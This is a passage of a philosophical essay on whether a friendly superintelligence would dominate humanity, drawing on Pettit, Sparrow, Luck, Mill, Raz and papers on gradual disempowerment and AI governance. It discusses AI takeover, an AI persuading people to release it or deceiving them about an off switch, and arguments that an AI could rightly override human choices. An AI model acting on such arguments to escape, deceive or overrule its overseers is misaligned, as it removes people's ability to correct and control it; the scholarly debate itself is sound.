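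Someone can also interfere with a person without dominating them. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) repeats Pettit's example of an alcoholic who is grateful to someone for locking up the drink. If the alcoholic asked for this beforehand, the person with the key is carrying out his wishes. Republican theorists think of good laws in much the same way. A tax interferes with everyone who pays it, but it need not dominate them if they share control over the government that sets it.

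Pettit thinks people need protection from interference only for their basic liberties, such as speaking, associating with others, moving house and managing their own affairs. They have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, a standard he calls the eyeball test.

The claim that kindness doesn't end domination is most convincing in cases like Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, where law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Pettit imagines a Torvald who is entirely good-willed and even regrets having this power. In Pettit's view, Nora would still not be free, because she would depend on his goodwill.

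Most readers will probably agree, but perhaps for other reasons. A husband's goodwill can run out. A law that puts a wife under her husband also insults her, because she is as capable of running her life as he is. A superintelligence that was certain to stay kind, and really was more capable than people, would have neither fault. Pettit himself quotes the philosopher Jake Zuehl's remark that the wrongness of slavery and caste is "heavily overdetermined". Stories about kind masters therefore can't show that unchecked power would still be bad if everything else wrong with having a master were gone.

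### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow considers several ways an AI's friendliness might make its power harmless. The simplest is that the AI would interfere only when this was good for people. Sparrow answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. On Pettit's account, power that serves people's interests is compatible with their freedom only if they can contest it when they think it no longer serves them.

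A more deferential AI might ask people what they wanted, listen to their deliberations and then carry out their decisions. It would be an executive rather than a legislature, an idea Sparrow takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but he says that power is compatible with liberty only when it is "hostage to reason". By this he means that a government must listen to reason and justify its actions in terms that citizens accept, and that citizens must be able to check it if they are not convinced, in the last resort by overthrowing it. An AI might listen to reason, but people worry about making a superintelligence friendly precisely because they expect it to outwit any attempt to restrain it, so citizens would have no way to check it.

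Sparrow moves quickly from an AI's intelligence to its power. In his 2026 paper, Pettit distinguishes an agent that can already interfere with you if it chooses from one that might come to have that ability. Only the first dominates you, though the second may be a reason to worry. A superintelligence that only proved theorems on an isolated computer might be of the second kind, since it would have to acquire resources before it could interfere with anyone. But if it knew it could persuade someone to release it within an hour, it would be hard to deny that it already had the power to interfere. Sparrow's assumption that a superintelligence has this power is therefore fair for an AI that runs much of the world, but less obviously fair for every possible superintelligence.

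Sparrow also applies the eyeball test, arguing that people could not look a superintelligence in the eye as equals. He expects them to pander to it, as dogs do to the people who feed them, and to find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it would react. This is the weakest part of his case, because people who knew that the AI was reliably friendly would have little to fear from it and nothing to gain by flattering it.

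Pettit's recent version of the eyeball test asks whether another's power of interference gives people good reason for fear or deference, whatever they actually feel. People might be entirely at ease with a superintelligence and still fail the test, if power is a reason for deference even when its holder will never misuse it. Pettit thinks it is. He says that a person under another's power has two grounds for concern, the probability of interference and the power itself, and that the second remains however small the probability becomes. The eyeball test offers no argument for this view to someone who doesn't already share it.

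Sparrow concludes that if superintelligence is a real prospect, concern for freedom gives people strong reason to halt the research that might produce it. He allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. The benefits would have to be spectacular, as the end of most disease presumably would be, and he thinks people should see the prospect as a threat rather than a promise.

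### An AI that could never want to harm anyone

Some researchers hope to guarantee that an AI would never turn against people. Sparrow distinguishes two forms of this guarantee. It might be certain that the AI will never want to harm people, or the AI's design might make wanting to harm them impossible. He says the first would not be enough, because the AI could still "eat" us if it wanted to, so people would still be subject to its whims.

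Sparrow thinks the second would preserve human freedom, but he has three doubts about it. Something that cannot form certain desires may not be a real agent, or really intelligent. People probably could not impose such limits on a superintelligence. If they did, they would lock in the machine's idea of their interests, which might differ from their own.

The doubt about agency is the easiest to answer. In *Freedom, AI and God*, Morgan Luck (2024) points out that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this stops them from being agents. Luck allows that being incapable of many more desires might.

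Sparrow's distinction has a deeper problem, because the second AI also fails the test he uses against the first. A strong man who could never bring himself to hit anyone is still strong enough to do it, and could if he wanted to. Likewise, an AI that cannot want to harm people could still harm them if, impossibly, it did want to. So either the test is wrong or no AI design could make people free.

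A better question is who controls the limit. Luck quotes the philosophers Samuel Arnold and John Harris, who define power as arbitrary unless effective rules or procedures reliably give the person under it control over its use. If people had designed the limit, understood it and could revise it, it would work rather like a constitution and give them some control over the AI. If their great-grandparents had fixed it and nobody could now change it, they would be safe but have no control. Sparrow and Luck disagree about whether that safety would be enough.

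### Luck's comparison with God

Luck uses the example of boarding a plane to explain why the question matters. Normally the worst outcome is a crash and the best is a safe arrival, and most people accept the odds. If the best possible outcome were a hijacking that everyone survived after a traumatic few days, nobody would need to know the odds to refuse to board. If Sparrow is right about the best case, nobody would need to know the odds to refuse to build a superintelligence either.

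Luck sets out Sparrow's argument in four steps:

1. We ought to want freedom.
2. If so, we ought to want a world in which nothing dominates us.
3. If we ought to want such a world, we ought to want it to contain no friendly superintelligence.
4. So we ought to want there to be no friendly superintelligence.

The third step depends on two further claims. The first is that if we do not want domination, we should not want anything that can interfere arbitrarily in people's choices. The second is that a friendly superintelligence could interfere in this way.

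Luck then replaces the AI with God, whom the philosopher Richard Swinburne conceives as an omnipotent, omniscient and perfectly free agent whose perfect goodness follows from these properties. This God need never have intervened in the world, but he must be able to. If Sparrow's argument is sound, it seems that we should not want God to exist either. That is awkward for anyone who hopes God exists, so Luck looks for a difference between God and the AI. He finds that Sparrow has already dismissed, in the AI's case, each feature that might save God from the charge of domination.

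| What might prevent domination | Why Sparrow thinks it fails for AI | Why it also fails for God, according to Luck |
|---|---|---|
| Good intentions | A benevolent dictator is still a dictator | God's goodness gives people no control over God |
| Consulting people first | They could not overthrow the AI | They could not overthrow God |
| Being unable to want to do harm | Such a machine might not be an agent | God cannot have immoral desires, yet philosophers usually count God as an agent |
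| Passing the eyeball test | People would not be the AI's equals | They are even further from being God's equals |

The comparison with God will not trouble someone who is willing to conclude that God would be a tyrant, but many people who value freedom also hope that God exists. The Latin Bible calls God *Dominus*, the Roman word for a slave's master, and generations of thoughtful believers have known they were under a power they could not check and have been glad of it. This is some evidence against the claim that such a power must be bad.

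Believers may have reasons that do not apply to an AI. For Swinburne, God's goodness is no accident, because a perfectly free being that knew what was best would always do it. An AI's goodness would depend on how people had trained it. Hoping that God exists is also different from appointing a ruler. Someone might be pleased to discover that she lived under a kind king and still vote against founding a monarchy. Luck's example is a very advanced and benevolent alien civilisation that could interfere with people but would do so only when this was right. He finds it suspect to wish that no such civilisations existed, and he has a point. But few people who would be glad that these aliens existed would ask them to take charge.

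Believers can also give a simpler reply than Luck's. They can agree that God's power takes away some of their freedom and say that God's existence is worth that loss. This reply rejects the second step, which infers too quickly that because we want to be free, we want nothing to exist that would dominate us. A person can want freedom but want other things more. Luck instead rejects the first step, at least in its full strength.

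### Two futures and optimal freedom

Luck's case against wanting to be completely free depends on two imagined futures. In both, humanity uses a friendly superintelligence to develop technologies that transform people and, despite the AI's efforts, make them extremely decadent. To protect their luxury, they decide to attack any alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or is close to building one. In one future, the AI can't act against human interests, and humanity eventually destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can do so when appropriate, and stops the attack before it begins.

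The future in which the AI intervenes is clearly better, although its AI dominates people. Luck concludes that we should want an AI that never acts against our interests for the wrong reasons, rather than one that never acts against them at all. He therefore revises the first step to say that we should want to be "optimally free", meaning free, but not so free that nothing could dominate us for the right reasons. The AI would leave people as much freedom as possible while keeping the ability to interfere when that was right, and it would count the loss of freedom as a reason against interfering. For example, Luck thinks it would be wrong to stop a parent who scolded a child a little too harshly, but right to stop one who burned a child with a cigarette.

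A republican can accept almost all of this. The aliens have basic liberties too, or something very like them, and in the worse future they are at the mercy of a humanity that nothing can check. An AI that stopped the attack would prevent far more domination than it caused. The example also doesn't show that the AI's power over people would be harmless, just as a prison sentence can be entirely justified and still be bad for the prisoner. The two futures support the claim that something else can outweigh domination, but they don't establish Luck's stronger claim that people should object to being dominated only when it is wrongful.

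People might also try to get the better future without giving up control. While they were still decent, they could instruct the AI to prevent any future massacre, as the alcoholic asks a friend to lock up the drink. If their corrupted descendants could cancel the instruction, they would do so before the attack. If they couldn't, they would be living under a power they did not control, even though their ancestors had chosen it. Ordinary constitutions raise a milder form of this difficulty, since they are hard but rarely impossible to amend. Luck's example is strong because it leaves no comfortable compromise between keeping control and preventing the massacre.

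The weakness of optimal freedom is that it depends on the AI's judgement and gives people nothing of their own to rely on. Suppose an AI decided that mountaineering caused too much grief and closed the mountains. If it was right, climbers would have lost only freedom that they should not have wanted, but they would be no more able to challenge the decision if it was wrong. An optimally free person has exactly as much freedom as the AI thinks best, which is how Pettit's employee might describe her position under her boss.

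### Parents and children

Luck cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus's republican account of parenthood to show that domination can be acceptable in ordinary life. Parents can interfere with their children in ways that do not serve the children's interests, and much of the time nobody would know. Gheaus argues that making this impossible would harm children more than it helped them, because they need adequate care and intimacy, and a family under constant supervision could hardly provide either. She still thinks parents should raise their children in the least dominating way they can.

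Gheaus's argument is persuasive about families, but the comparison with AI is weak in several places. An eight-year-old girl depends on her parents because she can't yet run her own life, and much of their job is to prepare her to do so. In ten years she can leave home, and in forty they may depend on her. Humanity would not grow up in this sense, because the gap between people and the AI would never close unless people became superintelligent themselves.

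Neighbours, teachers and courts also check parents' power, and the state can take a child away from parents who abuse it, so parents' domination is far from complete. A superintelligence that nothing could check would be more like a parent on a desert island. According to Gheaus, children's need for intimacy as well as care justifies parental power. People may need medicine from an AI, but it is not obvious that the AI must have unchecked power over them to provide it.

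Luck accepts that people are not relevantly like children, and says he is not arguing that humanity is too immature to govern itself. He uses the example of children only to show that domination is sometimes permissible, and one good case is enough to show that. But the domination of children is temporary, partly supervised, and justified by their need to develop. An AI's domination of people might have none of these features.

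He also doubts that a real AI would be the right kind of ruler. He says he is not particularly confident that it would try to optimise people's freedom, but he hopes he would not begrudge its existence if it did. In practice, he and Sparrow are closer than their titles suggest, since neither recommends building a superintelligence and relying on its kindness. They disagree about whether people would lose anything they should want to keep if it did turn out to be kind.

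### Whether an off switch would end the domination

Sparrow objects that people could not check a superintelligence, and a reliable power to switch it off would seem to give them that check. In 1970 *Life*'s reporter asked why people would not simply unplug a computer that got out of hand. Minsky replied that switching off a system that defended a country or ran its economy would be like cutting off the country's food supply.

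A town that gets all its water from one reservoir can't credibly threaten to close it, even if the mayor has the key. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) makes the general point that a formal power to override an AI isn't enough if people lack the practical capacity to use it. To have that capacity, people would need another way to keep their hospitals open after switching the AI off.

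Why the switch works also matters. If the AI could resist but always chose to obey, people would still be relying on its goodwill, as they already were in everything else. Similarly, if a king promises to abdicate whenever his subjects ask, they still depend on him to keep his promise. A switch that the AI physically could not block would be better, but the AI might still deceive people about when to use it, and Pettit counts deception as interference. An honest AI might persuade them never to use it. That would not be domination in Pettit's sense, but if nobody ever wanted to press the switch, it would be hard to tell whether anyone could.

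Suppose that the switch works, that people can afford to use it and that they can judge when they should. They would then have a real check, though a crude one, rather like a country in which citizens could abolish the government but not appeal against a parking fine. Pettit describes three powers that citizens need to take away from a state, and they give a finer measure of an AI's domination than asking whether anyone could overthrow it:

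- *Corralling power* keeps people inside its jurisdiction. An AI would have it if nobody could choose to live outside its reach.
- *Discriminatory power* allows a ruler to treat similar people differently. General rules and independent courts restrain this power in a state.
- *Discretionary power* allows a ruler to impose whatever general laws it likes. Elections, protest and legal challenges restrain it.

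Discriminatory power might be the easiest of these to take from an AI. If its decisions were public, people could discover that it had refused one woman permission to build by the river but allowed ten others in the same position to do so, even if they didn't understand why. Discretionary power looks much harder to restrain, because people need some idea of whether a general rule serves them before they can contest it, and they might have to ask the AI.

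Pettit proposes a test for whether such restraints are good enough. If the state builds a prison near someone's house, she should have good reason to think it was just tough luck, and not a sign that the authorities are hostile or indifferent to her. Being sure that a friendly AI would never be hostile does not meet this test, because Pettit requires her reason to come from a system of control in which she has an equal share. Rost thinks nobody yet knows what such control could mean when the ruler radically outperforms the people contesting its decisions.

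### If a few people hold the switch

An AI that obeyed its controllers perfectly would not dominate them. But if its controllers were the directors of one company, everyone else would be under the directors' power instead of the AI's. Assuming that the AI is well-meaning does not solve this problem, because a perfectly obedient AI would follow harmful instructions as well as kind ones.

Recent work on republican freedom and AI is mostly about this sort of power. Hamilton argues that social media algorithms already subject people to companies they cannot hold to account. When a man used ChatGPT to create a chatbot candidate for mayor, OpenAI cut off his access, which ended the candidate's campaign. Hamilton calls the decision reasonable but points out that a private company removed a potential candidate from the ballot. Before an important election in Turkey, X censored some posts at the request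 of the country's leaders, and Turkish citizens had no say. Hamilton wants users to have more control over the algorithms they deal with, and wants institutions above the level of the state that can hold multinational companies to account.

In *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, Maas argues that even seemingly innocent AI systems can dominate people, because the liberties people need to function as equals increasingly depend on such systems. In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, Lang (2025) considers the objection that someone more powerful could use people's personal AI advisers to manipulate them. He replies that his blueprint for these advisers, if honoured, should rule out third-party interference, but a republican would ask who could make a company honour it.

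Two other philosophers, Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, think algorithms could reduce domination. According to Hamilton, they argue that an algorithm has no will of its own, leaves officials less discretion, and is not made harsher by hunger or a bad mood. They add that it must not simply transmit the will of its creators. Their view may well be right about software that assesses loans, but it does not extend to a superintelligence, at least if we accept Pettit's account of agency. Pettit describes an agent as a system that can reliably pursue a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its picture of the world, and a superintelligence could do this better than any government.

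If everyone shared control of the switch, the majority might dominate each individual. The philosopher Niko Kolodny makes this objection to Pettit's theory of the state, arguing that any body strong enough to check the government would itself be an unchecked power. Pettit replies that a people can act together only in ways they already have a plan for, such as voting a government out. Drivers who follow the rules of the road act together to avoid collisions, but this does not enable them to attack cyclists together, because they have no plan for it.

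The reply is convincing for elections, but it could fail with a superintelligence. If an AI carried out any instruction from a majority, the majority would no longer need its own plan for persecuting a minority, because the AI could devise and execute one. Shared control would be safest if it let people stop the AI without letting them direct it against anyone, as an off switch does, though crudely.

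### Complaints that do not depend on Pettit

Some philosophers reject Pettit's account altogether. Hamilton names Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer as defenders of the older idea that freedom is the absence of interference. On this view, an AI's power matters because the AI might use it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of the AI turning hostile is an excellent reason to worry, but that reason disappears if we assume the AI is certain to stay friendly.

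If a friendly AI closed the mountains to save lives, it would reduce climbers' freedom under any definition. Someone who defines freedom as non-interference would weigh that loss against the lives saved, and might object strongly if the AI banned many other things too. But she would have no complaint about an AI that could close the mountains and never did.

Kolodny thinks subordination explains our dislike of masters better than domination does. By subordination he means standing beneath another person in a social hierarchy, and he holds that people have a claim against it. On his account the superior must be an individual human being. He thinks it makes sense to rank a person below the officials who run a state, but not below a collective body such as the state itself. A superintelligence is not an individual human being either, so by this standard it could not subordinate anyone, however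 far it surpassed them.

This leads Kolodny and Pettit to nearly opposite conclusions about who should be in charge. For Kolodny, the complaint would be against the people behind the AI, and if nobody were behind it, there would seemingly be no complaint. For Pettit, removing the AI from human control would only give people a different master. Kolodny traces the dislike of inferiority to the pecking orders of other social animals, but people may not feel it only towards other people. Hofstadter's comparison with cockroaches suggests that he would feel something like it towards a machine.

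The blog essay *The Solved World* objects to a friendly superintelligence out of concern for people's authorship of their own lives. It considers the suggestion that an AI should handle medicine and logistics and leave relationships, creative work and politics to people. The essay argues that if the AI decided which parts of life to leave to people, those parts would be "enclosures", however large and comfortable, and people might not notice any difference.

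Many free people live within limits that somebody else designed. A constitution drafted two centuries ago decides which matters a citizen may settle for herself, yet she does not usually feel enclosed by it, partly because she and her fellow citizens can amend it. If people had drawn the boundary around the AI themselves and could move it, the word "enclosure" would no longer fit. The complaint about enclosure is therefore also mainly about control, and someone who sees nothing wrong with unchecked power as long as its holder is kind has little reason to share it.

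## Handing authority to something we made

"Handing over to AI" can mean giving an AI work while keeping authority over it, as people do when they set its limits and can still change them. It can also mean giving up that authority, or leaving the future to machines altogether. A good argument for letting an AI plan bus routes is not enough to justify letting it rule.

### Three kinds of handover

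People who delegate a decision can still take it back. A city council that lets an AI set the traffic lights can return to the old timings tomorrow if drivers hate the new ones.

To surrender authority is to give it up permanently, as a country would if it let an AI make its laws and kept no means of repealing them. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), permanent disempowerment requires that people lose meaningful influence and any realistic way of ever getting it back. A century of dependence would not count if people could still end it. People could also be permanently disempowered while being numerous and rich.

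Succession means that machines replace humans in carrying on civilisation. For example, they might send ships without people to settle other stars, while the last humans live out comfortable lives on Earth.

People can delegate a great deal without losing control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and points out that someone can have it at one level without having it at another. An airline passenger chooses her destination even though she can't steer the plane. Humanity might likewise keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling its AI. But the passenger can choose another airline next time, and people who had surrendered their authority would have no such alternative.

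*AI takeover and human disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes two losses. People are incapacitated if they can no longer build good lives for themselves, and disenfranchised if humans no longer influence how civilisation develops. Under a friendly AI, people could be completely disenfranchised without being incapacitated. Most individuals already have almost no influence over civilisation and do not seem to mind much, but if people were disenfranchised in this way, humanity as a whole would have no influence either.

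### How delegation becomes permanent

A freight company lets an AI choose its routes but has a manager approve each one. A rival gets rid of its managers and delivers a day sooner, so the first company does the same. Students see no future in freight planning, and colleges stop teaching it. Ten years later the directors still have the right to take the decisions back from the AI, but they can't hire anyone who knows how to make them.

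*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that whole societies could lose control in this way without any AI seizing power or anyone choosing the result. The paper calls the decline in training "anticipatory disinvestment" because it can begin before machines can do the work. Once the last people who could take over have retired, a society has surrendered the work rather than delegated it.

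Being needed gives people power as well as purpose. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments have served people fairly well largely because they needed people to run. Workers have earned about 60% of American national income for over a century, and their work gives them both money to spend and the option of going on strike. Governments need people to pay taxes, obey the law, and serve as soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. A government with automated police and enough revenue from taxing AI companies would not need its citizens for any of this.

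Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which relies on income such as oil revenue and can therefore ignore its citizens. The comparison is reasonable, but Norway is a partial counterexample. It was already a stable democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one. Good institutions can apparently survive after a government loses some of the dependence on its citizens that helped create them, though Norway still needed its people for nearly everything besides oil revenue.

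People could gradually hand over authority without suffering for it. In the milder version that Kulveit and colleagues describe, crime falls, public services improve and elections continue, while politicians increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the law is. A friendly AI might warn people what was happening, or insist on training human successors to the freight manager, but it would have no reason to if it cared only about their comfort and not their freedom.

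Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse. Real societies also resist, as people form movements, pass laws and fight over new technology. People react to expectations as well as events, as when customers withdraw their money because they fear their bank will fail. Fear of losing control could therefore provoke a conflict long before control was lost.

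He is right that a smooth slide is unlikely. But resistance works best while people are still needed, because nobody has to negotiate with strikers whose work a machine already does. People also have to notice the danger in time, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that decreases in human control may be too subtle to detect before people have lost authority. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone, which might hide the loss of control because a team that includes a human looks as though a human is in charge.

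### Whether knowing better gives a right to rule

Some people would not regret the loss, since the AI would make better decisions. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. The answer that Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, gives is the "service conception", on which an authority earns its position by helping people do what they already have reason to do. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, sets out three requirements:

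1. A person would act better on the reasons that already apply to her by following the authority than by relying on her own judgement.
2. In the matter at hand, it is more important for her to get it right than to decide for herself.
3. She can find out, reliably, that the first two requirements hold.

Placani gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member wants the club to run well, and the board is better placed than she is to weigh the risks. She doesn't much care about the toys, so deciding for herself matters little. The rule therefore replaces her own weighing of the reasons, and she doesn't keep reconsidering the question.

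A friendly superintelligence would meet the first requirement on almost every subject. The second would still keep it out of some decisions, such as whom to marry. Under Raz's theory, a being therefore gains authority one subject at a time, and even the wisest has no general right to rule. Placani objects that people may have no common scale for comparing getting a decision right with making it themselves. A nurse whose AI tells her to become a lawyer could believe the AI was right and still not know whether that was reason enough to obey it.

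The philosopher David Estlund denies that knowledge brings authority. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), he calls the inference from knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon may know that a patient needs an operation, but she is entitled to operate mainly because the patient consents. Similarly, if one religion were true, its followers would know important things that other people did not, but they would not be entitled to govern unbelievers.

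Estlund requires a justification for a ruler's authority that everyone with a "qualified" point of view could accept. This standard excludes people who are crazy or vicious, who would otherwise have a veto. He thinks democracy can meet it in much the way a jury does. A jury sometimes gets the verdict wrong, but its procedure does better than a coin toss, and a jailer who privately thinks a convict is innocent may not let him go.

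In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund used the argument to oppose giving economists more votes. The economist Bryan Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that an accurate "because I know best" is a much better justification than "because there are more of us".

Estlund's argument is harder to use against a superintelligence than against economists. Few reasonable people would doubt the medical knowledge of an AI that had cured most diseases. They could still doubt its moral knowledge, for example about how to weigh liberty against safety, and that doubt is enough for Estlund's objection. But he also argues that someone can have authority over people who never consented to it, if refusing consent would be wrong. If an AI could save millions of lives only by ruling, refusing might well be wrong. His theory is more open to rule by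 AI than his slogan suggests, provided that all qualified points of view could accept the AI's reliability.

The philosopher Jason Brennan gives a different answer to Estlund in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*. His case for rule by the well informed does not need to claim that experts deserve power, only that incompetent people should not have power over others. Competence usually means being good enough, so human governments would not become unfit to rule just because they might all look incompetent beside a superintelligence, just as parents do not become unfit when better parents are available.

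The philosopher Daniel Viehoff argues in *Authority and Expertise* that obeying an expert makes sense only as a remedy for one's own unreliability. The remedy fails if the same unreliability affects the obedience. Someone who is bad at choosing investments may be just as bad at choosing an adviser. People who built an AI because they distrusted their own moral judgement would have relied on that judgement to decide what the AI should value.

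Rule by the best qualified is an old idea, which the political scientist Robert Dahl called guardianship. He criticised it in a book about the control of nuclear weapons, the kind of subject that seems too complex for ordinary voters. He said guardians would need to know what is morally right, know how to bring it about, and be willing to pursue the public good. An engineer can calculate what a missile would destroy, for instance, but she can't use engineering to decide whether it is right to threaten a city with it. Dahl thought no actual group of people met these requirements.

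A friendly superintelligence might meet all of them, so this part of Dahl's case concerns human guardians. Shaveko (2024), in *The democracy and substantive justice*, reports two further arguments from Dahl: an elite that knows what is right may not do it unless the people control it, and only the people can say who belongs to the elite. Assuming that the AI is friendly answers only the first argument, because someone must still decide whether it qualifies. Shaveko rejects both arguments on the ground that some people have more political virtue and competence than others. But those differences do not determine who should judge them.

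### Mill's good despot

In *Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill attacks the saying that despotism would be the best form of government if people could be sure of a good despot. His objection would apply even to a perfect guardian. He grants for the sake of argument that the laws would be good, the judges honest and the taxes light. He remarks that such a despot would have to be all-seeing, because he would have to follow every branch of government in every district with only twenty-four hours in a day, which would not be difficult for a superintelligence.

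Mill then considers what would happen to a "mentally passive people" if one man of "superhuman mental activity" ran everything for them. He argues that hardly anyone thinks hard about a question when their thinking can have no practical effect. A few scholars would study for pleasure, but the public would know politics only as people know a craft whose tools they have never held. Their sympathies would also shrink, because people come to care about the things they act for, and someone with nothing to do for his country will stop caring about it.

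He even thinks that in an advanced country a good despot does more damage than a bad one, because the good one saps people's energy. His example is the emperor Augustus, whose mild rule left the Romans with too little spirit to rebel against Tiberius. This part of the argument depends on the good ruler having a bad successor, and a friendly AI might have no successor.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three of Mill's arguments for democracy: it makes rulers take account of most people's interests, it leads to better-informed decisions, and it improves the character of citizens. A friendly superintelligence would care about everyone's interests and know more than any parliament, so only the argument about character would be left.

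The short experiments on persistence give that argument some support, but millions of chess players think hard about moves that have no practical effect. Many citizens in democracies also pay little attention to politics, so they would have less to lose than Mill supposed. The loss would probably be greatest among people who sit on juries, run unions or argue about the school budget, because they now have to understand opponents they can't overrule.

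An AI might try to avoid making people passive by letting them govern themselves and intervening only when necessary. Mill considers a despot who does this. A free press would produce independent opinions, and sooner or later the majority would oppose him. If he gave way, he would have become a constitutional king. If he refused, he would have to crush the opposition or live with a conflict that he would eventually lose. A superintelligence could avoid losing, and it might persuade people before a conflict began. Mill's remaining objection, that its subjects would hold their freedom only "on sufferance", is the same as the objection about domination.

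Mill makes an exception for temporary dictatorship in an emergency, if the dictator uses his power to remove obstacles to freedom. In *On Liberty* he also allows despotism over peoples he calls barbarians, provided that it aims at their improvement. Mill worked for the East India Company, and colonial rulers often used this argument. A superintelligence could apply it to all of humanity, perhaps with more justification than the Company had. But Mill thought such rule should prepare people to govern themselves, so his argument would not justify giving up authority permanently.

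### Rulers whose reasons people cannot follow

Mill's despot was human, whereas *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* (Rost, 2026) considers giving authority to a superintelligence. Rost argues that political theory has always assumed that rulers and ruled are "cognitively comparable", meaning that they think in similar enough ways for the ruled to judge what their rulers do. Rost tests what happens without that assumption. The superintelligence in this case at least tries to do its job, has authority over one limited area, such as checking that countries keep to treaties, and must have its powers renewed regularly. Human institutions have the legal right to suspend or dissolve it.

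The framework sets six conditions, and failing any one of them is enough to make a proposal inadequate.

| Condition | What it asks | Result for the superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | Can anyone make it explain itself and face consequences? | In doubt, but technical progress might help |
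| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | In doubt, but technical progress might help |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest its power? | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels of government can't? | Fails, but better institutions might help |
| Resilience | Could society cope if it broke down? | Fails, but better institutions might help |

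Rost's explanation of legitimacy starts from a 2016 ruling by the Supreme Court of Wisconsin. The court allowed judges to consult a program that scored defendants' risk of reoffending, but not to let the score determine the sentence. The company that made the program treated its workings as a trade secret, so nobody outside the company could examine them. Rost calls this opacity, which disclosure or better tools could cure. A superintelligence's reasons might be incomprehensible, which is worse because people could have full access to them and still not understand them.

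Existing institutions can fail in one respect and make up for it in another. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, but legislators can still question its governor, compare inflation with the target and appoint someone else. With a superintelligence, all these checks would depend on its overseers being able to judge its work, so the checks would tend to fail together. This is Rost's most useful finding, because it means adding committees might not add protection.

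A critic could object that a superintelligence was bound to fail the framework's test because the framework comes from democratic theory. Rost answers that existing institutions get varied results, and that central banks, for example, do fairly well on accountability. This shows that the test can distinguish between human institutions, but the critic could still say that its criteria are wrong for a different kind of ruler. Rost partly agrees, and says that each failure may reveal a limitation of the theory as well as a fault in the proposal.

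The conclusion about legitimacy also depends on whether the AI's reasons would be incomprehensible. Rost expects them to be, because an AI that used only reasoning people could follow would lose its advantage. That seems hasty, since finding an argument is often much harder than following it. An AI might find excellent policies that it could justify in two pages. Rost accepts that the failure would then be solvable.

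### Trusting a track record

People rely on pilots and anaesthetists without understanding what they do. Raz's theory likewise requires only that people can tell whether following an authority works, so an AI with a long enough record of success might not need to explain itself.

An AI's track record is good evidence about decisions that are frequent and similar and that soon produce visible results. Suppose an AI has made 1,000 such decisions without a serious mistake. If its true error rate were 0.3%, it would still have about a 5% chance of making no serious mistakes in 1,000 decisions (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). The record therefore doesn't rule out an error rate of about three in a thousand, which would be alarming for decisions that could end civilisation, even though it would be excellent for bus timetables.

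Rost raises two further difficulties. To judge a policy, people need some idea of what would have happened without it. They could give an AI's flood defences to half the towns along a river and compare the damage, but after the AI had run the whole world for fifty years, they would have no other world to compare it with. The AI might also be the only one able to tell whether a measure of success, such as reported happiness, still reflected what people valued. A friendly AI would tell them the truth about this, but people were supposed to use the record to help establish whether the AI was friendly.

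People can therefore rely on a track record instead of understanding for many delegated tasks, and Rost suggests limiting an AI's role to areas where people can judge the results. But a track record can't replace understanding if people surrender authority permanently, because they would do so only once and could not test it beforehand.

### Mind children

None of these arguments depends on who made the ruler. Some people think it matters that humanity would have created the ruler, because parents expect their children to take over from them. The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines our "mind children" in a 1988 book of that name. In *Robot* (1999), he argued that they would be humanity's best hope for the long term, and that people should give them every advantage and step aside when people had nothing more to contribute. He hoped the machines might support humanity in a comfortable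 retirement.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that succession was inevitable. He argued that no single body speaks for humanity, that researchers will work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will eventually gain the most power. He thought people could choose to see the machines as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to fear. Even if succession is inevitable, that is not a reason to welcome it. Jedlička also cites the historian Alex Roland's view that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

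Stewart rejects a related idea, that AI is the next stage of evolution and so has a natural right to lead. Evolution gives no such rights. It also produced the smallpox virus, and people did not wrong the virus by eradicating it.

A better argument for succession appeals to impartiality. If the machines would live longer, happier and wiser lives than people do, insisting that the future belong to humans looks like prejudice in favour of one's own species. The argument fails if the machines feel nothing, because their achievements would then do them no good. If they do have good lives, the argument gives people a reason to create them and treat them well, but no reason to make way for them, at least while there is room for both.

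The comparison with children also fails in several ways. Parents leave their house to their children because they are going to die, and they rarely have to give it up just because the children have become smarter than they are. Couples decide for themselves to have a child, whereas a few companies would be making heirs for everyone. Most importantly, people already have children, who might reasonably ask why their inheritance should go to a machine.

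### What makers owe

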